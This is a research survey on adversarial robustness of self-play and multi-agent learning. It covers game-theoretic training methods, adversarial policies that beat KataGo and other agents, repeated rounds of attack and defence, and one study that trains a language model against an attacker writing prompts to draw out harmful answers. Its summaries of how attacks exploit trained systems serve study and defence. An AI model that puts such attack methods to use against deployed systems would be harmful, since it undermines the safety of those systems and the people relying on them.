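The guarantee concerns averages, so an equilibrium player can still lose individual games. The player also may not win by much against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even on average against everyone, including someone who always plays rock.

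Equilibrium policies in rock-paper-scissors and poker have to randomise. Because Go players move in turn and see the whole board, Go has a deterministic policy that is unexploitable, although nobody can compute it. The loop that includes KataGo therefore comes from KataGo's errors, whereas rock, paper and scissors form a loop however well people play.

### Chasing the latest opponent

Suppose a training method for rock-paper-scissors repeatedly computes a best response to the latest policy. Starting from rock, it produces paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each policy wins 100% of rounds against the previous one, but after a thousand steps the exploitability is still 1, the worst possible.

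Neural networks change gradually, but small steps don't solve the problem. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, give an example in which player 1 picks a number $x$, player 2 picks a number $y$, and player 2 pays player 1 the product $xy$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players continuously adjust their numbers in whichever direction helps them, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x$$

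The rate of change of $x^2 + y^2$ is $2xy - 2xy = 0$, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. With steps of a finite size $\eta$, each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the players spiral outwards.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, trains against the average of all past opponents instead of the latest one. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update for each player as

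$$\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\text{BR}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the player's average policy so far and $\pi_{\text{BR}}$ is a best response to the opponent's average. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both start with rock go on to play paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. (When two moves are equally good, they take the one they haven't just played.) After nine rounds, the average consists of four rocks, two papers and three scissors, and an opponent who knows this can win only 1/9 per round. After $n$ rounds the figure is $1/n$.

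Only the average of the past policies converges. The policy from round 1,000 is still pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors, and it loses every time to the right reply. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to deploy the average instead of the latest best response, for instance by drawing one past policy at random before each game and using it until the end. Neural fictitious self-play, a version for large games, trains a second network to imitate the average.

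Wang and colleagues mention convergence proofs of this kind as one reason to hope that self-play would produce robust policies. But the proofs assume accurate best responses. The version Karthikeyan and Pant use allows errors only if they shrink to zero as training goes on, and a reinforcement learning algorithm with a fixed budget per round is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

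A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Plain self-play is enough in a transitive game, because a policy that beats the latest version also beats everything that version could beat. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy become more transitive as skill rises. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width stands for the amount of cycling at that level (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The shape is narrow at the upper end because there are few ways to play extremely well, and narrow at the lower end because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

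"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles of strategies exist. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits of information through early moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies occurs somewhere in the game, including a cycle through all of them. Each strategy in the pattern has a number. It signals that number with its opening moves, decodes the opponent's number, looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and plays accordingly. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

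No sensible player would use these strategies. The evidence that cycles become rarer among the strongest players comes from sampling, not from the theorem. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 artificial players per game, mostly by varying how far they searched ahead, and found the most cycling at middle strength. For Go, they used only a three-by-three board. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

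Wang and colleagues object that if the claim were right, comparisons involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and the loop with the novice shows otherwise. The strength of this objection depends on the version of the claim. In the strict version, policies fall into layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. All members of a loop must then share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as a novice. The strict version therefore can't be a useful description of Go at KataGo's level.

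A looser version only requires that a group of strong policies, mixed in the right proportions, does at least as well as a weaker group. The Go results are compatible with this, since one member of the strong group may still lose to a weak specialist. But it is little help to someone deploying a single policy.

The sampling also matters, because a collection of search programs or human games will rarely include anything like the cyclic adversary, which nobody would build except to beat KataGo. The spinning top may describe the opponents that a strong policy ordinarily meets but not those trained to beat that policy. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may find very weak strategies that happen to beat the opponents they were trained against.

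### Policy-space response oracles

If one opponent is too few, a natural remedy is to train against several. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) first measured the problem in a simple game of laser tag. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in their random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. Combined reward fell by 34 percent on the smallest map and 72 percent on the largest. The drop shows that each agent had adapted to the one opponent it knew, although combined reward doesn't measure exploitability.

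Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows.

1. Give each player one policy, such as random play.
2. Play every policy of player 1 against every policy of player 2, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game, and compute a mixture over each player's policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player against the opponent's mixture, which stays fixed in the meantime.
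5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing payoffs and return to step 3.

The method's behavior depends on the rule used in step 3. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest policy, the method trains only against the latest opponent. If it weights all policies equally, the method becomes fictitious play. If it computes an equilibrium of the table, the method becomes an older algorithm called double oracle.

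Suppose double oracle starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors. It adds paper, the best response to rock. The equilibrium of the rock-and-paper table is to play paper, so it adds scissors. The table now contains the whole game, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and no other strategy does better against it. With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it did here.

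Approximate best responses make PSRO's stopping test unreliable. Suppose the best attacker found in training gains $g$ against the current mixture, and a perfect attacker would gain $\delta$ more. The mixture's exploitability is then $g + \delta$, but training measures only $g$. When PSRO stops finding profitable responses, it may have reached an equilibrium, or the learning algorithm may no longer be able to find the remaining attacks.

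Lanctot and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly in Leduc poker, which has only six cards. PSRO's exploitability fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. However, PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO had learned to adapt to other players' flaws but lost some precision in doing so.

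### DeepNash and regularised learning

Fictitious play and PSRO both produce a mixture of policies, which is awkward to store and deploy. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) changed the learning process so that the latest policy itself converges. Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. The paper's program, DeepNash, learned the game by self-play without searching ahead.

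The $xy$ game shows the idea. Add a penalty that pulls both numbers towards zero:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y - \alpha x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x - \alpha y$$

Now $x^2+y^2$ shrinks at the rate $2\alpha(x^2+y^2)$, and the players spiral into the equilibrium. They settle there because the pull is towards zero, which happens to be the equilibrium. A pull towards any other point would make them settle somewhere else.

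DeepNash's algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics, therefore keeps moving the reference point. It begins with an arbitrary reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and changes player $i$'s reward to

$$r_i \;-\; \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a_i)} \;+\; \eta \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\pi_{\text{ref},-i}(a_{-i})}$$

where $-i$ means the opponent and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull. A player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and receives the opponent's payments. Next, both policies change gradually, with an action becoming more likely if it does better than average, until they come to rest. The resting point then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

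Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The reference policy shows heads 99.9 percent of the time. At the first resting point, the player who wants a match shows heads 89.6 percent of the time and the opponent 26.3 percent. This is still far from the equilibrium of 50 percent each, and an opponent who always showed tails would win 0.79 per game from the matching player. Further rounds of training bring both players closer to equilibrium.

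For small games in table form, the resting points have been proved to converge to an equilibrium. In Stratego, neural networks only approximate each step, and DeepNash also uses a separate rule to discard very unlikely moves. Computing a best response is intractable, so nobody knows how exploitable DeepNash is. Perolat and colleagues infer that it is close to equilibrium from how well it plays. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight other programs. These are average-case results, and none of the opponents was a policy trained to beat DeepNash.

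### How exploitable are policies trained by self-play?

Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have millions of decision points, but computing a best response takes under two minutes. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, DeepNash's algorithm and a regret-based method with three general-purpose policy gradient algorithms. One of those three was proximal policy optimisation, which was also used in the robot attacks.

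None of the specialised methods outperformed the general-purpose ones. This is surprising after the circles in the $xy$ game, but Rudolph and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The general-purpose algorithms also limit the size of each step and reward randomness, which is much of what makes DeepNash's algorithm stable. The best results came with a randomness bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Some of self-play's bad reputation may come from those defaults. However, the comparison covers only one algorithm of each specialised kind, and all methods were still improving when training stopped.

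Even the better methods produced policies with clear weaknesses. One of them had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a form of hidden-move Hex, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a table of every decision point and favours actions that would have done better in the past, reaches an exploitability hundreds of times lower in both games. Exact fictitious play reduces exploitability much more slowly. After 512 iterations of each method in hidden-move tic-tac-toe, its policy was about 250 times as exploitable as that of the best regret method.

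Self-play has meanwhile produced superhuman players in much larger games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses a plain policy gradient method to train an agent that beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, 189–67 and 32–18. KataGo had at least as good a record against people and still lost to adversarial policies, so results like these can't rule out a successful adversary.

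Measured exploitability can also be too low if the best responses used to compute it are weak. Karthikeyan and Pant trained racing cars by fictitious play with several learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms appeared to converge to low exploitability, but one produced cars that drove in circles and the other produced cars that often left the track. A car that drives in circles is easy to beat, so the learned opponents were presumably too weak to exploit this. Cars trained with Karthikeyan and Pant's proposed method crashed in 4 of 20 races against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 11 of 20 for a rival method. They describe their method as reliably avoiding collisions, which overstates this result.

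### Where the theory stops

Size is the most obvious limit. Algorithms can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its payoff table, but the table has a row for every complete plan, and even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ plans. Regret methods avoid this table by storing decision points instead of plans, but as Perolat and colleagues note, they work only if all the decision points fit in storage, which rules out Go.

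Finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Lanctot and colleagues note that the problem is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one.

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy may guarantee nothing useful. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone, and so is everyone playing tails. But a player who chooses heads while the other two choose tails loses 2 in every round, although all three are following equilibrium policies. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because policies from different equilibria work equally well together. In the three-player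 game, a player can limit the average loss to 1 per round by tossing a coin, which amounts to treating the other two as a single opponent.

Attacks on observations cause a different problem. Suppose a robot should turn left in state A and right in state B, and an attacker can make either state look like the other. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the robot turns left when it sees A and when it sees B. Its chances of turning the right way, in the worst case, are

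$$\min(p,q)\ \text{in state A}, \qquad 1-\max(p,q)\ \text{in state B}$$

The best policy for A always turns left and the best policy for B always turns right, so no policy is best in both. In an ordinary zero-sum Markov game, one policy can be optimal from every state. With perturbed observations, a robust equilibrium that is optimal from every state need not exist.

Finally, an equilibrium only applies to the game it was computed for. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) let an attacker remove some of a player's legal actions in Leduc poker. A player trained by fictitious self-play went from about breaking even to losing 1.58 per hand.

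### Exploiting others without becoming exploitable

An equilibrium policy wins less than it could against weak opponents, and trying to win more creates risk. The player described earlier chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Playing the equilibrium with probability $1-t$ and paper with probability $t$ wins an average of $0.25t$ per round against this player, but would lose an average of $t$ per round if the player switched to always playing scissors.

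Poker players can sometimes avoid this. Ganzfried and Sandholm derived bounds on how far a player can safely depart from equilibrium. An opponent who makes certain mistakes loses money even to an equilibrium player, who can then risk those expected winnings on exploiting the opponent and still secure the value of the game overall. This doesn't work in rock-paper-scissors, because an equilibrium player breaks even on average against every opponent and so has no winnings to risk.

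Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained a network to play Leduc poker while learning its opponent's habits. During training, the network imitated a blend of equilibrium play and the best response to its current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play was

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.40 or more, the network learned only from the best response.

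Against 12 new opponents, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did. Most of this advantage came from one opponent who raised far too often, against whom it gained 0.821. Its average gain against the other eleven was about 0.04. It did worse than equilibrium play against four opponents, including a loss of 0.171 against one who called too much.

Caen and colleagues call the network nearly as safe as an equilibrium policy because it did only 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play against an equilibrium player. That test can't establish safety, since an equilibrium player doesn't try to punish mistakes. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper would pass it too. The network needs a test against an opponent trained to exploit it, perhaps one that plays recklessly for a hundred hands and then changes its style.

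## Does training against adversaries remove the weaknesses?

An obvious response to a successful adversary is to train the victim against it. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner from You Shall Not Pass, which their adversary had beaten by lying in a heap. One copy of the runner trained only against the adversary, and another trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker, picked at random before each game. Both methods cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent.

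The copy trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The copy trained against both did better, but the normal blocker won 57 percent of games against it, up from 48 percent against the original runner. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the original runner relied on features that help against normal blockers but are easy for an adversary to manipulate. If so, unlearning them would make the runner worse against normal blockers.

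They then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and they also beat the original runner. The old adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. The retraining did help, because a strange pose was no longer enough to win, and tripping is a fairly sensible way to block a runner. Gleave and colleagues thought that repeating the retraining with a growing pool of opponents was a promising direction.

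### What would count as a robust Go program?

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested training against adversaries on KataGo, where they thought a defence had an unusually good chance of working. KataGo's average play is far better than any human's, and an opponent can only make legal moves. The defenders also knew in advance what to defend against, because the cyclic attack is simple enough to explain to a novice.

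Nobody can compute exploitability in Go, so "Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" proposes three working definitions of robustness. One is human robustness, which means that the program doesn't lose games a person could have saved. The test involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program isn't human-robust against that opponent. Without the observer, the person would have to guess when a program such as KataGo was about to blunder, or outplay it for the whole game.

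Training-compute robustness is the least computation that anyone needs to train an adversary that wins often enough. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $p$, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\left\{\, C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) \;:\; \Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p \,\right\}$$

where $C$ is the cost of training the adversary, which may use no more computation per move than the victim. At the 50 percent level, this can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, since a copy of $\pi$ wins half its games against the original. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than what that attack cost. It gives no indication of how much cheaper the cheapest attack might be.

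Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's results improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare each adversary with a copy of the victim whose search is fixed at 512 visits. If the victim needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, extra search does little to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

### Starting games from prepared positions

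KataGo's developers had begun their own defence in December 2022. They started 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written positions that contained cyclic groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. David Wu, KataGo's developer, reported in a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically within two months. The new networks performed well against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the May 2023 network, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

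Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had had a year of this training. They continued training the May adversary against successive KataGo networks, and it won 65 percent of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, possibly because the defence had left it fewer shapes to choose from.

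They also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, to encourage it to find a different one. It found what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, the adversary captures them, and KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a group of the adversary's stones that had been dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves they make illegal. The adversary won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman.

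Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, so the cyclic training probably didn't create the flaw. The gift attack is also less of a threat in practice, because it becomes less effective as KataGo searches more. *Adversarial policies in Go* adds that the attack requires more precise play at higher visit counts and that people find it difficult to learn.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. The extra training took 293 V100-days, or about 0.7 percent of the compute used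 to train KataGo by then, and the adversary was still improving when they stopped.

This is the last published test of a KataGo network against an attack trained on that network, and its result may not hold for KataGo today. Larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test, began to appear in the same month. In 2026, KataGo switched to a new design based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. However, we would expect a better network to play more strongly even if it still misjudged rings.

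### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence relied on other people to find attacks. Tseng and colleagues next tried alternating between finding attacks and training against them, starting with the 2022 KataGo as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general strength.

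At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained with in more than 95 percent of games, and it also beat all the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100 percent, even though the adversary's strategy would lose to an amateur. The adversaries kept changing the ring and especially the group inside it. Some made that group very large, others made it small, and the last one built a diamond. The victims had to learn each version more or less separately, whereas a person who knows how to beat one version can beat them all.

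In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did badly against its victim when the victim searched 16 or more positions. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer than the ones just before it, beat every victim in the series, including those three. A team that had stopped after round eight might therefore have wrongly concluded that the defence was working. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier adversaries' training had got stuck refining a mediocre attack. The final victim still lost 42 percent of its games to the ninth adversary at 65,536 visits.

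That adversary had an advantage an outsider wouldn't have, because it had trained against all the intermediate victims. So Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against only the final victim. The first left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the victim lost the ring by protecting a connection when it should have captured some of those stones. This adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The other opened each game by passing several times, and its win rate fell from 91 to 5 percent over the same range.

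### Changing the network

The remaining defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo then used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested in 2023 that this was part of the problem. To judge whether a group will survive, a program must track the group's liberties, the empty points next to it. A convolutional network can do this by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours, a shortcut that Wu thought would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But when the stones form a ring, a count comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties twice.

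A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals. It had much the same weakness as KataGo. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a version trained further won 78 percent at 65,536.

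| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo December 2023, prepared positions | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo December 2023, prepared positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, prepared positions | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
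| KataGo May 2024, prepared positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo May 2024, prepared positions | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New, stones open to capture | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New, stones open to capture | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
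| After nine rounds | New, opens by passing | 512 | 9% | 91% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The compute shares include all the training that an adversary inherited from earlier versions. The original attack's share is 10 percent here, not 14, because Tseng and colleagues estimate the compute used to train KataGo to be higher than Wang and colleagues did. The 467 percent figure is so high because the transformer trained for only 563 V100-days. Adapting the old adversary to it took about 409 V100-days, which is a lot relative to the victim's own training, so this result is weaker evidence than the others about how much compute an attack needs.

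None of the defended programs is human-robust, because they still lose to attacks that a human could beat. In every game with the cyclic attack, an amateur could take over from the program and win by capturing the group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. A player can beat the gift attack simply by not giving the stones away.

### Is the attacker or the defender better off?

Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as many. That is an average of 31 V100-days per patch and 568 per attack. Although patches took less compute, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker. The figure for a patch doesn't include finding the attack. Developers who want to find attacks before release have to spend that compute too, and a later attacker needs only one that they missed.

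The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the ninth adversary won 59 percent of games after 7,337 V100-days of training, more than three times what the original adversary had needed to win 97 percent. The two adversaries trained only against the final victim became almost harmless at 4,096 visits. More search did not protect the undefended KataGo in this way.

The fading of the new attacks is weak evidence that the victim is robust. Their training had stalled, and the ninth adversary exploits weaknesses in the same victim that persist at 65,536 visits. The 4 percent therefore describes only what one particular adversary could do. The higher compute figures likewise apply only to the attacks that Tseng and colleagues happened to find. At low visits, the hardened victim may even have taken no more compute to attack. An adversary passed 60 percent against it at 256 visits after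 500 V100-days, sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended KataGo.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes several such rounds in research on image classifiers. Training against simple one-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, which led to a defence called defensive distillation, which other attacks then broke. Something similar happened in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), where AI coding agents spent eight generations attacking and defending the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. In generations five and six of the humanoid run, the attackers started targeting the new defence itself. There was only one run per robot, so this may not be typical.

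Training with an attacker can still reduce the damage considerably. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model together with an attacker that wrote prompts to elicit harmful answers, then tested other attack methods directly against the trained model. The success rates of two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45.0 to 7.2 percent and from 48.8 to 10.0 percent. The success rate of a third method, GCG, fell from 61.6 to 25.3 percent. The defence worked best against readable prompts, which it had concentrated on.

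### Why don't the patches generalise?

Tseng and colleagues see two gaps. First, training lacks variety. A self-play opponent evaluates positions the same way the program does, so the program may never explore positions that both misjudge. Second, the networks learn too little from each example. After training on many kinds of ring, both the May 2024 KataGo and the final victim of the nine rounds lost to another kind.

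These two gaps make each other worse because rings differ in so many ways. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be in a race to capture a group outside it. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. Self-play covers ordinary fights of this complexity well enough because they come up all the time, but large rings are rare. Each adversary finds one or two cases that the victim gets wrong and then gains nothing by finding more.

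The transformer's defeat led Tseng and colleagues to rule out convolutional networks as the cause and to name self-play training as a likely remaining candidate. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) complicate both conclusions in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions in which the ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of its games and the mixed network lost 24 percent.

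Architecture seems to matter, at least against an old attack. The mixed network might well do worse against an adversary trained to beat it, which Ju and colleagues didn't try. The 70 percent figure comes from a network that learned from human games rather than self-play. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples would explain both its losses and KataGo's. (Ju and colleagues' networks are much weaker than KataGo and began in dangerous positions, so some of the losses may just be bad play.) Wu, who was more than 70 percent confident in this general picture in 2023, blamed the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. The transformer result counts more against the role of convolutional networks than against the role of scarce data.

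### Untested remedies

If the problem is that there are too many kinds of ring, one remedy is to train against many more of them. Finding attacks took almost all the computation in the nine-round experiment, so Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that need less computation, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activity inside the victim's network instead of searching for real positions that would have the same effect. They also suggest looking for training methods that let the victim learn more from each attack, ideally so that it could handle rings in general after seeing a few, as a person can.

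Policy-space response oracles and DeepNash's algorithm, described in the previous section, might discover the cyclic attack on their own and train away the weakness it exploits. But neither has an obvious way to avoid the difficulty seen in the nine rounds, and policy-space response oracles would miss attacks whenever their learning algorithm stalled, as happened in rounds five, six and eight.

Tseng and colleagues also propose letting the victim keep updating after deployment, while an attacker is still learning how to beat it. Every attack in this section was trained against a frozen victim, which could lose the same way thousands of times. A victim that learned from its first few defeats would be much harder to beat, and patches took little compute (31 V100-days on average), which suggests that this could be practical. But an attacker who can practise on a private copy would have a finished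 attack before facing the deployed victim, and in some applications even one defeat is unacceptable. Updating also changes the system after it has been validated, so the validation may no longer hold.

### Does robustness cost performance?

The final victim of the nine rounds was a worse Go player than the network it started from. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo beat it in 66 percent of games. In principle, robustness needn't reduce strength, because perfect play in Go would be both the strongest and the most robust. Some of the lost strength may come from the set-up, since Tseng and colleagues switched off several of KataGo's usual training features for simplicity. KataGo's developers cared more about general strength, so their own defence used a far smaller share of adversarial positions.

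Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, studied this tension in simulated walking and running robots. Their attacker doesn't control an opponent but makes small changes to what the robot observes. In the left-or-right example of the previous section, such an attacker could make it impossible for any policy to be best in every state. The theory here rules that out by allowing only changes that leave the best action the same. Under this restriction, some policy is optimal both with and without the attacker, so the two goals

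$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi}\min_{\nu} V^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

have a solution in common. Here $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi\circ\nu}$ is its reward when the attacker $\nu$ alters its observations.

In practice, policies trained against the strongest attacker earned 32 to 72 percent less in normal conditions than those with ordinary training, although they did far better under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the loss to the training algorithm, which improves a policy in small steps. A very strong attacker lowers the score of every fragile policy, including those that lie between robust ones. Training then gets stuck at a poor robust policy, because the small steps towards a better one would first lower the score. In a small example that they could map completely, about a third of starting points led to a poor policy that no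 small step could improve.

Their remedy is to train against a milder attacker, which picks the observation that most changes the robot's action probabilities, whether or not this reduces the robot's reward much. The method also mixes in some ordinary training. The table gives the average reward in normal conditions, then the reward under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | Milder attacker plus ordinary training |
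|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

With the milder attacker, normal performance is at most 7 percent below that of ordinary training, and for two robots it is higher. Much of the drop in normal performance that seemed to come with robustness in these tasks was therefore due to poor optimisation. Whether the same is true of training against opponents is an open question, since an opponent in a shared world can do more than distort what the victim sees. Even the improved policies are far from safe. The hopping robot still loses 64 percent of its reward under the worst of the six attacks, and an attack that wasn't tested might do more damage.

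## What happens when the adversary is a member of the team?

An attacker can also take over a member of the team, such as one robot in a swarm or one program in a cooperating group. The other members then depend on an agent that is working against them.

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a team whose members all receive the same reward. Each agent chooses its actions based on its own history of observations, and the training algorithm adjusts all the policies together to maximise the team's expected discounted reward.

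During training, the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations, but afterward each agent acts alone on what it observes. Because the agents can't confer, they have to anticipate each other, so they learn conventions.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues found such a convention in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen (*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, 2025). One policy had learned to expect both cooks to circle clockwise. Circling counterclockwise works just as well, but the policy got stuck when its partner did so. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, two groups of policies trained by self-play with different amounts of randomness couldn't work together at all.

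Self-play gives a cooperative agent little practice with adversarial teammates. Its training partner learns to avoid exposing the agent's weaknesses because doing so lowers their shared reward, whereas an opponent in a zero-sum game gains by finding them.

### Taking over one agent in five

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a StarCraft II team of two Stalkers and three Zealots that fought an identical team. They trained a policy for one Stalker to minimise its team's reward and kept the other four agents fixed. The table compares this policy with simpler ways of choosing the Stalker's actions, over 500 games each.

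| Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Policy trained to minimise team reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Lin and colleagues then got almost the same result without controlling the Stalker directly. They changed its observations just enough that its own network chose the harmful actions, and the team again won no battles.

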